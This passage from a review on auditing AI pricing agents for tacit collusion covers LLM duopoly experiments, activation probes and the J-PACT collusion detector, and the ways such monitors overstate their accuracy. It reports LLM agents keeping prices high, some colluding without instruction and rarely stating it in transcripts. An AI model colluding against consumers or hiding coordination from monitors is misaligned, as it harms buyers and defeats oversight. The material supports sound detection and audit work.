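An auditor with the stored prompts and replies can read everything the agent carried forward and rerun any period with one price or one sentence changed. Replies vary at random, so each test needs many repetitions on the same model version. The log doesn't show how the model uses the text, which depends on its weights, including whatever it learned about pricing during training.

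### The first experiments

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) introduced a design that several later studies copy. Two GPT-4 agents set prices in the standard market for 300 periods. Each prompt contained the history of the last 100 periods and the agent's own "plans and insights". The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention coordination or retaliation. The prompts included neither the demand formula nor the fact that the rival was a program.

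Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. The first told the agent to avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive prices to gather data, and added that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the Nash level with both versions but were much higher with the first. With that version, prices sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level. Agents given the first version could also state, when asked, that lower prices sell more. An August 2026 revision of the paper reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2.

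Unlike Q-learners, these agents needed no training in the market, so a firm could start using one immediately.

### Fear of price wars

The agents' written plans suggest that they kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war, of which 221 were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of those came from agents with the first version of the instructions.

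Because so few sentences can't explain much by themselves, Fish and colleagues tested their effect. They went back to periods 2 to 13 of every run, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its insights, and asked for a new price. The price rose by 0.039 on average, about 9 per cent of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. When they inserted a sentence about undercutting instead, the price fell by 0.038. Erasing the insights may also have affected the price, but they did this in both tests and used the same histories, so the gap of 0.077 between the two results must come from the sentences.

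This is good evidence that the agents act on a written fear of price wars. Whether their rivals would actually start one is a separate matter. Fish and colleagues ran a regression of each firm's price on both firms' prices in the previous period, using periods 101 to 300:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of own last price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Effect of rival's last price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

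They interpret the positive effect of the rival's price as reward and punishment, and the effect of the firm's own price as a sign that punishments last for several periods. But the estimated response is too weak to deter undercutting. Suppose firm 1 cuts its price from 1.925 to 1.66 for one period and then returns to 1.925. With the first version, firm 2's price would be about 0.027 lower in the next period, and this reduction would roughly halve in each period after that. Firm 1 would lose about 0.026 of profit in total, roughly a third of the 0.074 it gained from the cut.

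A regression on ordinary price movements may understate the response to a large undercut, or overstate it if the two prices drift together. Forcing one agent to undercut would be a better test, and it would be easy to run because the researcher only has to edit the price table.

### Markets with different models

Competing firms may well buy pricing software built on different language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* tests this situation in a version of the standard market with four firms, where the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. It uses the cheapest model from each of four providers, with reasoning set to the minimum. Each agent sees the last 20 periods and its own notes, which consist of a plan and an insight of at most 40 words each. The study covers 11 combinations of models, each run 20 times for 200 periods.

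When all four firms used the same model, the results over the last 50 periods were:

| Model | Average opening price | Average final price | Profit index | Price index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.50 | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 3.00 | 2.29 | 0.72 | 1.33 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 2.74 | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 1.87 | 2.62 | −0.15 | 1.78 | 0 of 20 |

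The GPT agents look competitive on the profit index alone, but their prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that they lost most of their customers. An auditor therefore needs both indices.

Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices. The profit index was 0.92 when two Gemini firms faced two Claude firms. It was 0.73 when two Gemini firms faced two DeepSeek firms, while markets with only Gemini or only DeepSeek firms averaged 0.48. When each firm used a different model, the index was 0.02. This last result is the most secure, because the differences for two-model markets aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. GPT firms also kept markets from settling. Prices settled in 11 of 100 runs with them and in 102 of 120 runs without them.

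Gemini led prices upward because it started highest and stopped cutting at a higher level than the others, but its rivals gained more from this than it did. In the markets they shared, Gemini firms charged 1.85 on average and had a profit index of 0.59, while DeepSeek firms charged 1.79 and had an index of 0.87. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. In the markets with all four models, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

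The leaders rarely retaliated. After period 30, when a rival first moved at least one cent below it, a Gemini firm cut its price in the next period 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude firm did so 18 per cent of the time. Some of these undercuts were probably too small to be worth punishing, and the study didn't force larger ones. Still, prices seem to have stayed high more because agents stopped changing them than because of any threat of retaliation, so although they were above the competitive level, they are only weak evidence of collusion.

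### Erasing the notes

Erasing sellers' written memory did not lower their high prices in a small pilot reported in *Sticky Collusion* (2026), because the sellers could still read the earlier price in the public record of trades and match it. GPT-6-Luna ran all five sellers and five buyers. The sellers could chat with one another, and a simulated chief executive pressed them to raise margins. After 20 hours of trading, the experimenters copied each of five sessions and continued the copies under different conditions. In one copy of each, they removed the pressure and erased the sellers' memory and chat, and those sellers kept charging the same price for all ten remaining hours.

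The public record thus served the same function as private memory, and an auditor who erased only an agent's notes would leave that source in place. The pilot provides less evidence about collusion, since only one session, at $97.13, was trading clearly above the competitive price of $90 when the copies were made. The other four sessions kept their ordinary prices in the same way.

*Sticky Collusion* also repeated the duopoly of Fish and colleagues five times. In three runs, both firms settled into a band around the monopoly price after 13 to 23 periods. In the other two, they stayed above it. Replacing a firm with a new agent with no history ended the coordination, but prices rose because new agents started near the price ceiling mentioned in their instructions. A change in price after an agent loses its memory may therefore reflect how that model behaves without history.

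The form of the history matters as well as its length. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that prices depend on how the software presents past results, whether the agents keep written memory, whether they see rivals' prices, and whom they compete against. In some of these setups, language models kept prices high even when products were identical, a case in which standard learning algorithms usually reach the Nash price.

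### What written reasoning can prove

Notes are useful evidence because they help an auditor choose which explanations to test. But the reason a model writes down may not be what produced its price, and its notes can also be wrong about the market. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, every firm stayed at its opening price of 3.00 in 4 of the 20 runs with only Gemini agents. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had an incentive to leave. Yet each firm was earning about 0.034 a period, less than half the Nash profit, and any one of them could have earned 0.54, roughly 16 times as much, by cutting its price to about 1.79.

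Counting words is no more reliable. DeepSeek agents mentioned price wars in 53 per cent of their notes and collusion in 34 per cent, more than any other model, yet their markets had much lower prices than those of Gemini or Claude. GPT agents mentioned collusion in only 0.1 per cent of their notes but charged more than a cartel would.

Fish and colleagues' replacement experiment is a better model for an audit. If changing a sentence in the note while keeping the price history fixed changes the next price, the sentence influences the price. If the price stays the same, the note may only describe a decision the model reached another way. This test doesn't help when the agents never write down their reasons.

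### Monitors that read activations

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a network's internal activations as input. They used a probe to score each agent, then combined the scores to judge whether some of the agents were colluding.

They tested this on NARCBench, a benchmark in which some agents receive private instructions to work against the group's task. They trained the probes on committee discussions, then tested whether the probes could detect collusion in other tasks, including a card game in which colluding players signalled through ordinary table talk. In the card game, the best method for each of four models reached an AUROC between 0.99 and 1.00. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen colluding run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one,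 so random guessing would score 0.5. A language model that read only the transcripts, with some examples as a guide, detected 11 of 20 colluding runs.

The monitor isn't told which agents might be colluding, and four agents can form 11 groups of two or more. One method uses the score of the most suspicious group and another averages the scores of all the groups, but neither was consistently better.

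Rose and colleagues also tested environments in which agents colluded without being instructed to. In one, the agents stated their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so a monitor that reads transcripts would have had almost nothing to find. The probes worked only partly in these environments.

A further method they describe could be used on price logs without any activations. An auditor who tests a log every day will eventually get a false alarm by chance. To limit this, the auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each relevant event by

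probability of the event if the firms collude / probability of the event if they don't

If the firms don't collude, the chance that the score reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the auditor keeps watching. Suppose an independent firm would charge a low price after 10 per cent of random undercuts, and a punishing firm after 50 per cent. A low price multiplies the score by 5 and any other price multiplies it by 0.56, so two low prices in a row bring it to 25 and raise the alarm. The 1-in-20 limit no longer holds if independent firms in fact charge a low price after more than 10 per cent of undercuts.

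### Concepts that two agents share

Probes have to learn from labelled examples of collusion. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, propose a detector called J-PACT that needs none. It uses a method that describes a model's activations as a weighted mixture of at most 25 words that the model is disposed to produce. Let z be the share of an agent's mixture that belongs to one concept. For agents i and j, the detector calculates

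gᵢⱼ = √(zᵢ × zⱼ)

and subtracts the average of the same quantity for pairs made up of i or j and an outsider. Negative results count as zero. If the shares are 0.09 and 0.04 for the two agents and 0.01 for each of two outsiders, gᵢⱼ is 0.06, the average with outsiders is 0.025, and the difference is 0.035. J-PACT averages these differences over concepts, layers of the network and rounds of discussion, then reports the pair with the highest score.

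Its accuracy improves with more rounds because evidence accumulates. On the committee task, the average AUROC for four models was 0.78 after one round, 0.90 after two and 0.92 after three. In the card game, it rose from 0.88 after one round to 0.99 after seven. Probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.99 on the committee task.

J-PACT scored 0.52, no better than guessing, on tasks that gave agents different roles. For example, two honest reviewers share concepts that a developer doesn't, which looks like a private understanding. Those tasks also provided only one round per agent. In markets, the method requires all the agents to run on the same model, but competing sellers may use different models. It also compares each pair with outsiders, so it can't be applied to a duopoly, which has none.

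### How monitors can seem better than they are

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found three problems with the tests behind such high scores.

First, a monitor may only be detecting the outcome. In their committee task, colluders count as successful if they all vote for a particular option. A rule that only checks for votes for that option has an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. A pricing study would have the same flaw if it labelled runs collusive because prices ended high and then included those prices in the detector's input.

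The second, more serious problem is that in most tests every colluder has been told to collude and no honest agent has, so a monitor can succeed by detecting the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. NARCBench's type of probe couldn't distinguish these refusers from colluders (AUROC 0.46). A new probe trained with refusers as examples scored 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instruction from the text and reran the model.

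Third, comparing a probe with transcript readers can make the probe look better than it is. In 57 per cent of attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote. Even a reader that knew every agent's public position caught only 5 per cent of attempts when allowed one false alarm per 100 honest runs. Most of the probe's advantage came from its access to the private instruction.

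Some signal remained after these corrections. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical instructions, let them choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. It scored 0.73 with the instruction removed, though the best version detected only 45 per cent of attempts at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. They also trained the collusive goal into some agents' weights, with no instruction in the prompt. A probe separated those agents from honest ones almost perfectly, but its original alarm threshold also flagged 21 to 28 per cent of honest runs, and the training material came from agents that had been told to collude. Their probe did no better than chance on another group's examples of collusion without instructions.

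Pricing agents that drift into high prices have no instruction for a monitor to detect, so these monitors mostly address a different case. A more relevant test could use the DeepSeek markets, where 5 of 20 runs with identical prompts ended near the monopoly profit and 10 ended near the Nash profit. A researcher could check whether activations from the opening periods are better than prices from those periods at predicting which runs end near the monopoly profit.

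All of these monitors need the model's activations as well as a log. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can recreate the activations by running the stored prompts through the model again. A firm that rents a closed model can't access the activations, so the auditor would need the provider's help.

### Checks for large text logs

When agents leave thousands of messages, errors in processing the log can also create or hide evidence of coordination. *Who Leads and Who Collects* had clean data from a simulation, whereas Murtuza had to work with 14,591 real edits to the German wiki. The analysis produced an eight-point checklist:

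| Check | What happened in the wiki data |
|---|---|
| Choose the events to compare without looking at who caused them | Every selected pair supported coordination |
| Use a two-sided test and report the direction | 88.6 per cent of close pairs of edits came from different agents, which was fewer than chance would give |
| Let one event have several labels | A broad label absorbed four rarer kinds of behaviour, whose counts fell to zero |
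| Calculate first and filter afterwards | Dropping agents with few edits hid pages that only they had written |
| Look for a few items that dominate the data | Eight general pages raised the number of pairs from 27,162 to 556,513 |
| Have a person read a sample | Searching for words such as "message" and "reply" found 33 communications, while the agents' own vocabulary found 4,320 |
| Inspect records after joining files | None of 5,217 deletions matched a page until Murtuza corrected the page names |
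| Read every field in the data | An overlooked field linked 62 edits to the deletions they reversed |

Prices also need a two-sided test, because a test for price cuts alone would miss an agent that charges more after an undercut.

Filtering a price log too early is also risky. An auditor who starts by removing sellers with few recorded prices may drop a newcomer that undercut the others for a week and then left, and that undercutting could be the only deviation in the log.

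## Price records from real markets and the auditor's access to them

A researcher running a simulation knows every firm's cost and can inspect its policy, but an outsider to a real market usually sees only prices. Studies of German petrol stations and Amazon sellers show how much an investigator can infer from price records.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government unit in real time. Drivers and rival stations' software can both look up the prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) used the records for 2016 to 2018 to study pricing software that became widely available in 2017.

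The records don't show which stations bought the software, so Assad and colleagues looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They tracked three markers for each station: how often it changed its price each day, the average size of the changes, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. For each marker, they tested every week w for a break. The usual statistic is

F(w) = [(S₀ − S_w) / k] / [S_w / (n − 2k)]

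S₀ is the sum of squared errors of a model without a break, S_w is the same sum when the model's k coefficients can change in week w, and n is the number of observations. The week with the highest F is the most likely date of a break. A station counted as an adopter if the most likely break dates for at least two markers fell within four weeks of each other. About 30 per cent of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in mid-2017.

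A station might also have raised its margin, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, for reasons unrelated to the software. For example, a capable new manager might have bought the software and also made other improvements. Assad and colleagues therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, since a brand's headquarters can subsidise it regardless of conditions at any one station. By this estimate, adoption raised margins by about 9 per cent on average.

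That average doesn't show that competition weakened, because the software might simply forecast demand better. Comparing local markets is more informative:

| Local market | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopted | No significant change |
| Two stations, one of which adopted | No change |
| Two stations, both of which adopted | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38 per cent |

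If better forecasting explained the higher margins, stations without local rivals and lone adopters should have gained too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the published version, reports the same pattern in markets with two or three stations, where margins rose only if every station adopted algorithmic pricing.

The size of the effect is less certain. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, summarise a later version of the analysis that used four markers and classified about 20 per cent of stations as adopters. In that version, the estimated rise was almost 40 per cent in markets with two or three stations where all of them adopted. A webinar announcement from MSI (2024) gives 30 per cent for the same kind of market.

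### What the petrol prices show about memory

In duopolies where both stations adopted, each station became more likely to follow a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The station with the higher price also became less likely to undercut the other. This is evidence that the stations responded to each other's recent prices, unless shared cost changes explain the matching. Reaction speed was one of the markers that defined an adopter, so some of the faster reaction follows from the method, and the difference between cuts and rises is better evidence.

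Matching a rival's price cut can deter undercutting if it happens before many customers have switched. Assad and colleagues suggest that the programs learned this. But the database has only prices and station characteristics, not the sales figures needed to calculate whether an undercut was profitable.

Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing, and Assad and colleagues also take this delay as a sign of learning. But a year is too short to fit easily with the simulations. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* points out that these stations changed prices about once an hour. At that rate, standard Q-learners, which need a million periods, would take 114 years, and even the paper's own faster algorithm, which needs 50,000, would take about six.

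Pretraining could explain part of the gap, since vendors say their software trains on historical data before it sets live prices. Managers might also have changed the settings, or a vendor might have released an update. Nobody observed the learning algorithm, so the price records can't distinguish these explanations.

The records also don't show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If competitors share a vendor, the vendor could coordinate their prices without either program learning to punish. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue that pricing algorithms can raise prices without collusion, and that one firm with a superior algorithm can be enough to start the increase.

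Harrington (2024) proposes a test of whether firms that use the same vendor's pricing software coordinated their decisions to adopt it. The average price charged by adopters should rise with the number of adopters if the firms coordinated, but not if they decided independently. The German margins seem to fit the pattern for coordinated adoption, but they would also fit it if stations adopted independently and their programs then learned to respond to each other. An investigator would have to rule that out before inferring an agreement.

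### Sellers on Amazon

Many Amazon sellers pay a repricing company to change their prices automatically. Most customers buy from the seller that Amazon features on the product page, which is usually the cheapest one. A typical repricing tool therefore sets the price slightly below the lowest rival's, down to a minimum chosen by the seller.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff finds that sellers who started using repricing tools lowered their own prices by 16.93 per cent, and that market prices fell by 9.67 per cent. Repricing companies developed "resetting" strategies to avoid price wars. These strategies regularly raise the price in the hope that competitors will follow. Market prices eventually rose by 11.4 per cent where a seller adopted a resetting strategy and faced fewer than six serious competitors.

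Overloads in the repricing company's system help to show that competitors were responding to the resets. The system sometimes skipped a scheduled reset when it was overloaded, and competitors' prices were about 1 per cent higher on days when the reset went ahead than on days when it didn't. The overloads had little to do with any particular product, so a shared change in costs is unlikely to explain the difference.

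An example shows how these rules raise prices. Two sellers take turns changing their prices for an identical product that costs them nothing to supply. Customers buy 20 − p units from the cheaper seller, where p is its price, so the monopoly price is 10. Seller 1 always undercuts by 1. Seller 2 does the same, except that it jumps to 16 whenever undercutting would bring its price down to 4. Prices fall by 1 at a time from 16 to 5, then jump back to 16. Customers pay about 9.6 on average, and the sellers together earn 89 per cent of the monopoly profit.

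However, neither seller is punishing the other. If seller 1 kept its price at 5, seller 2 would stay at 16, and seller 1 would earn 75 a period instead of about 50. In Musolff's model, an undercutting tool can't hold its price like this because it always charges just below its rival's price. The cycles are therefore supra-competitive but not collusive as defined here, although Musolff calls them tacitly collusive.

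The Amazon data give firmer evidence than the German data about conditioning on rivals' prices, because repricing tools react to those prices by design. They give weaker evidence about learning, because sellers chose their rules from a menu. Cycles were rare even among products with at least one seller using a repricing tool.

### Simulated agents with less time and unfamiliar rivals

Firms can't wait a century for their software to learn, and they might not train it against the rival it will meet. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) tests whether simulated agents still reach high prices under both limits. The researchers trained 500 pairs of Q-learners and then matched policies from different pairs. The new pairs kept learning over 10,000 rounds of play, which is about three months if prices change every 15 minutes.

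Luo and colleagues also considered which software a profit-seeking firm would choose. Each firm picked one of ten combinations of starting policy and learning rate, and the researchers looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would want to change its choice. When the firms had equal costs, one equilibrium had both choosing a fast-learning policy that had charged high prices in training, and their profit index was about 0.70. In another, the firms chose at random among several combinations, and the index was about 0.50.

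When one firm's cost was 1 and the other's was 0.8, high prices no longer lasted, because the lower-cost firm did better by competing. Calvano and colleagues had found high profits even with unequal costs, but both of their firms used the same learning settings. Adding less optimistic starting estimates to the choices also lowered the index.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of credible threats between the trained policies, so the agents did not seem to rely on punishments learned in training. Random starting policies that learned quickly scored about 0.65 when matched with each other, almost as high as the trained ones. Fast learning from optimistic estimates may therefore explain more of the result than any stored response to undercutting.

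In a smaller test, GPT-5 mini chose among four prices for 50 rounds. Two combinations of instructions and price history produced nearly monopoly profits, and in both, the history showed play against a cooperative opponent. Without history or strategic advice, the model usually charged the competitive price.

These results make fast coordination in real markets more plausible if firms buy pretrained software. But the high prices did not persist when costs differed modestly, and real competitors rarely have identical costs.

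### What regulators restrict and can inspect

The German register contains prices but no data on sales or policies. The repricing company's records are more detailed and include competitors' prices, the rules its clients chose, and some of those clients' sales and costs. An auditor needs legal powers to get records like these from an unwilling firm.

The American litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, shows what such powers may cover. Renters accused the company of helping landlords collude, and a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). In a separate government case, the Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets limits on RealPage's software without an admission of wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final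 Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, a property manager, treats the court's entry of the RealPage judgment as still to come in July 2026.

| | RealPage | Willow Bridge's own software |
|---|---|---|
| Other owners' nonpublic data when recommending rents | Prohibited, with a narrow exception for properties that lack data | Prohibited |
| Other owners' nonpublic data in training | Only if at least 12 months old and not from active leases | Companies' outside data prohibited, and no pooling of rents across owners |
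| Rents advertised to the public | Allowed | Allowed |
| Oversight | A monitor appointed by the court | An annual internal audit, with a report to the government |

RealPage may use other owners' rents to train only one model, which predicts whether a tenant will renew after receiving a rent offer. Willow Bridge may also use outside software if it complies with the RealPage judgment. To use other vendors' products, Willow Bridge must notify the government and obtain a certificate of compliance from the vendor.

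The age limit prevents RealPage from using a competitor's recent confidential rents to trigger a quick response, but two programs could still read each other's advertised rents and learn to punish undercutting, as the simulated sellers do. A monitor who checked only for confidential data would miss that punishment.

The judgment still lets landlords record in RealPage's software why they rejected a recommended rent, and it bars RealPage from discouraging such rejections. Those records would help an auditor separate the program's decisions from the landlords'.

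Clark and Ershov describe earlier European proposals that focus on responsibility for the algorithm. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission suggested that if evidence of harm emerged, firms in competition cases might have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement. It also suggested extending liability to outside companies that supply the technical expertise. A British expert panel wrote in 2019 that the law might need to change if more evidence appeared that algorithms were coordinating on their own.

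### Banning responses to rivals' past prices

Harrington's proposed ban on pricing rules that depend on rivals' past prices goes much further than the RealPage judgment, because it would cover even public prices. It would regulate the pricing rule, whereas competition authorities usually look for communication between firms.

Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could also test programs in simulated scenarios before firms deploy them and flag any that respond to price cuts with a trigger strategy.

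The Amazon results are a strong objection to a complete ban. Tools that undercut rivals also condition on rivals' past prices, and their adoption lowered market prices by almost a tenth. A ban would remove that competition along with any punishment, and would rule out some of the useful learning that Hartline and colleagues describe.

A ban on using rivals' prices as inputs would not reliably lower prices either. Courthoud's agents kept prices high while seeing only their own past prices, and a program can often infer a rival's price from its own sales. An authority would therefore do better to prohibit responses that make undercutting unprofitable and go beyond what a firm would do to protect its current profit. Enforcing that rule requires more detailed records than checking whether a program uses rivals' prices.

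### The fields an auditor needs

| Field to record | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Each price, with the time it took effect | Put undercuts and responses in order |
| Rivals' prices as the program received them, with the time of receipt | Measure the response to an undercut and replay the policy |
| Costs, stock, demand forecasts and other inputs | Compare periods with similar conditions |
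| Units sold and the cost of each unit | Estimate forgone profit and whether a deviation paid |
| The probability of every available price, saved when the program chose | Estimate regret and check a replayed policy |
| A flag for each random trial | Find undercuts that cost or demand changes did not cause |
| Model version, settings, and the date of every update | Avoid treating different policies as one |
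| The hidden state at regular intervals, and every reset | Restart a recurrent policy from the right point |
| The recommended price, the final price and the source of any override | Find responses that come from a manager or a second program |
| For a language model, the full prompt, notes and reply | Change one sentence or price and rerun the decision |

The auditor also needs a copy of each model version to force deviations and query the model. To test whether a punishment deters undercutting, the auditor needs the rival's records as well, or a reliable way to simulate the rival's behaviour.

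Saving price probabilities would take little space, since a program that chooses among 15 prices every hour produces about 131,000 a year for each product. The log should begin before the firm adopts the software and continue for well over a year afterwards, because the German margins took about a year to start rising.
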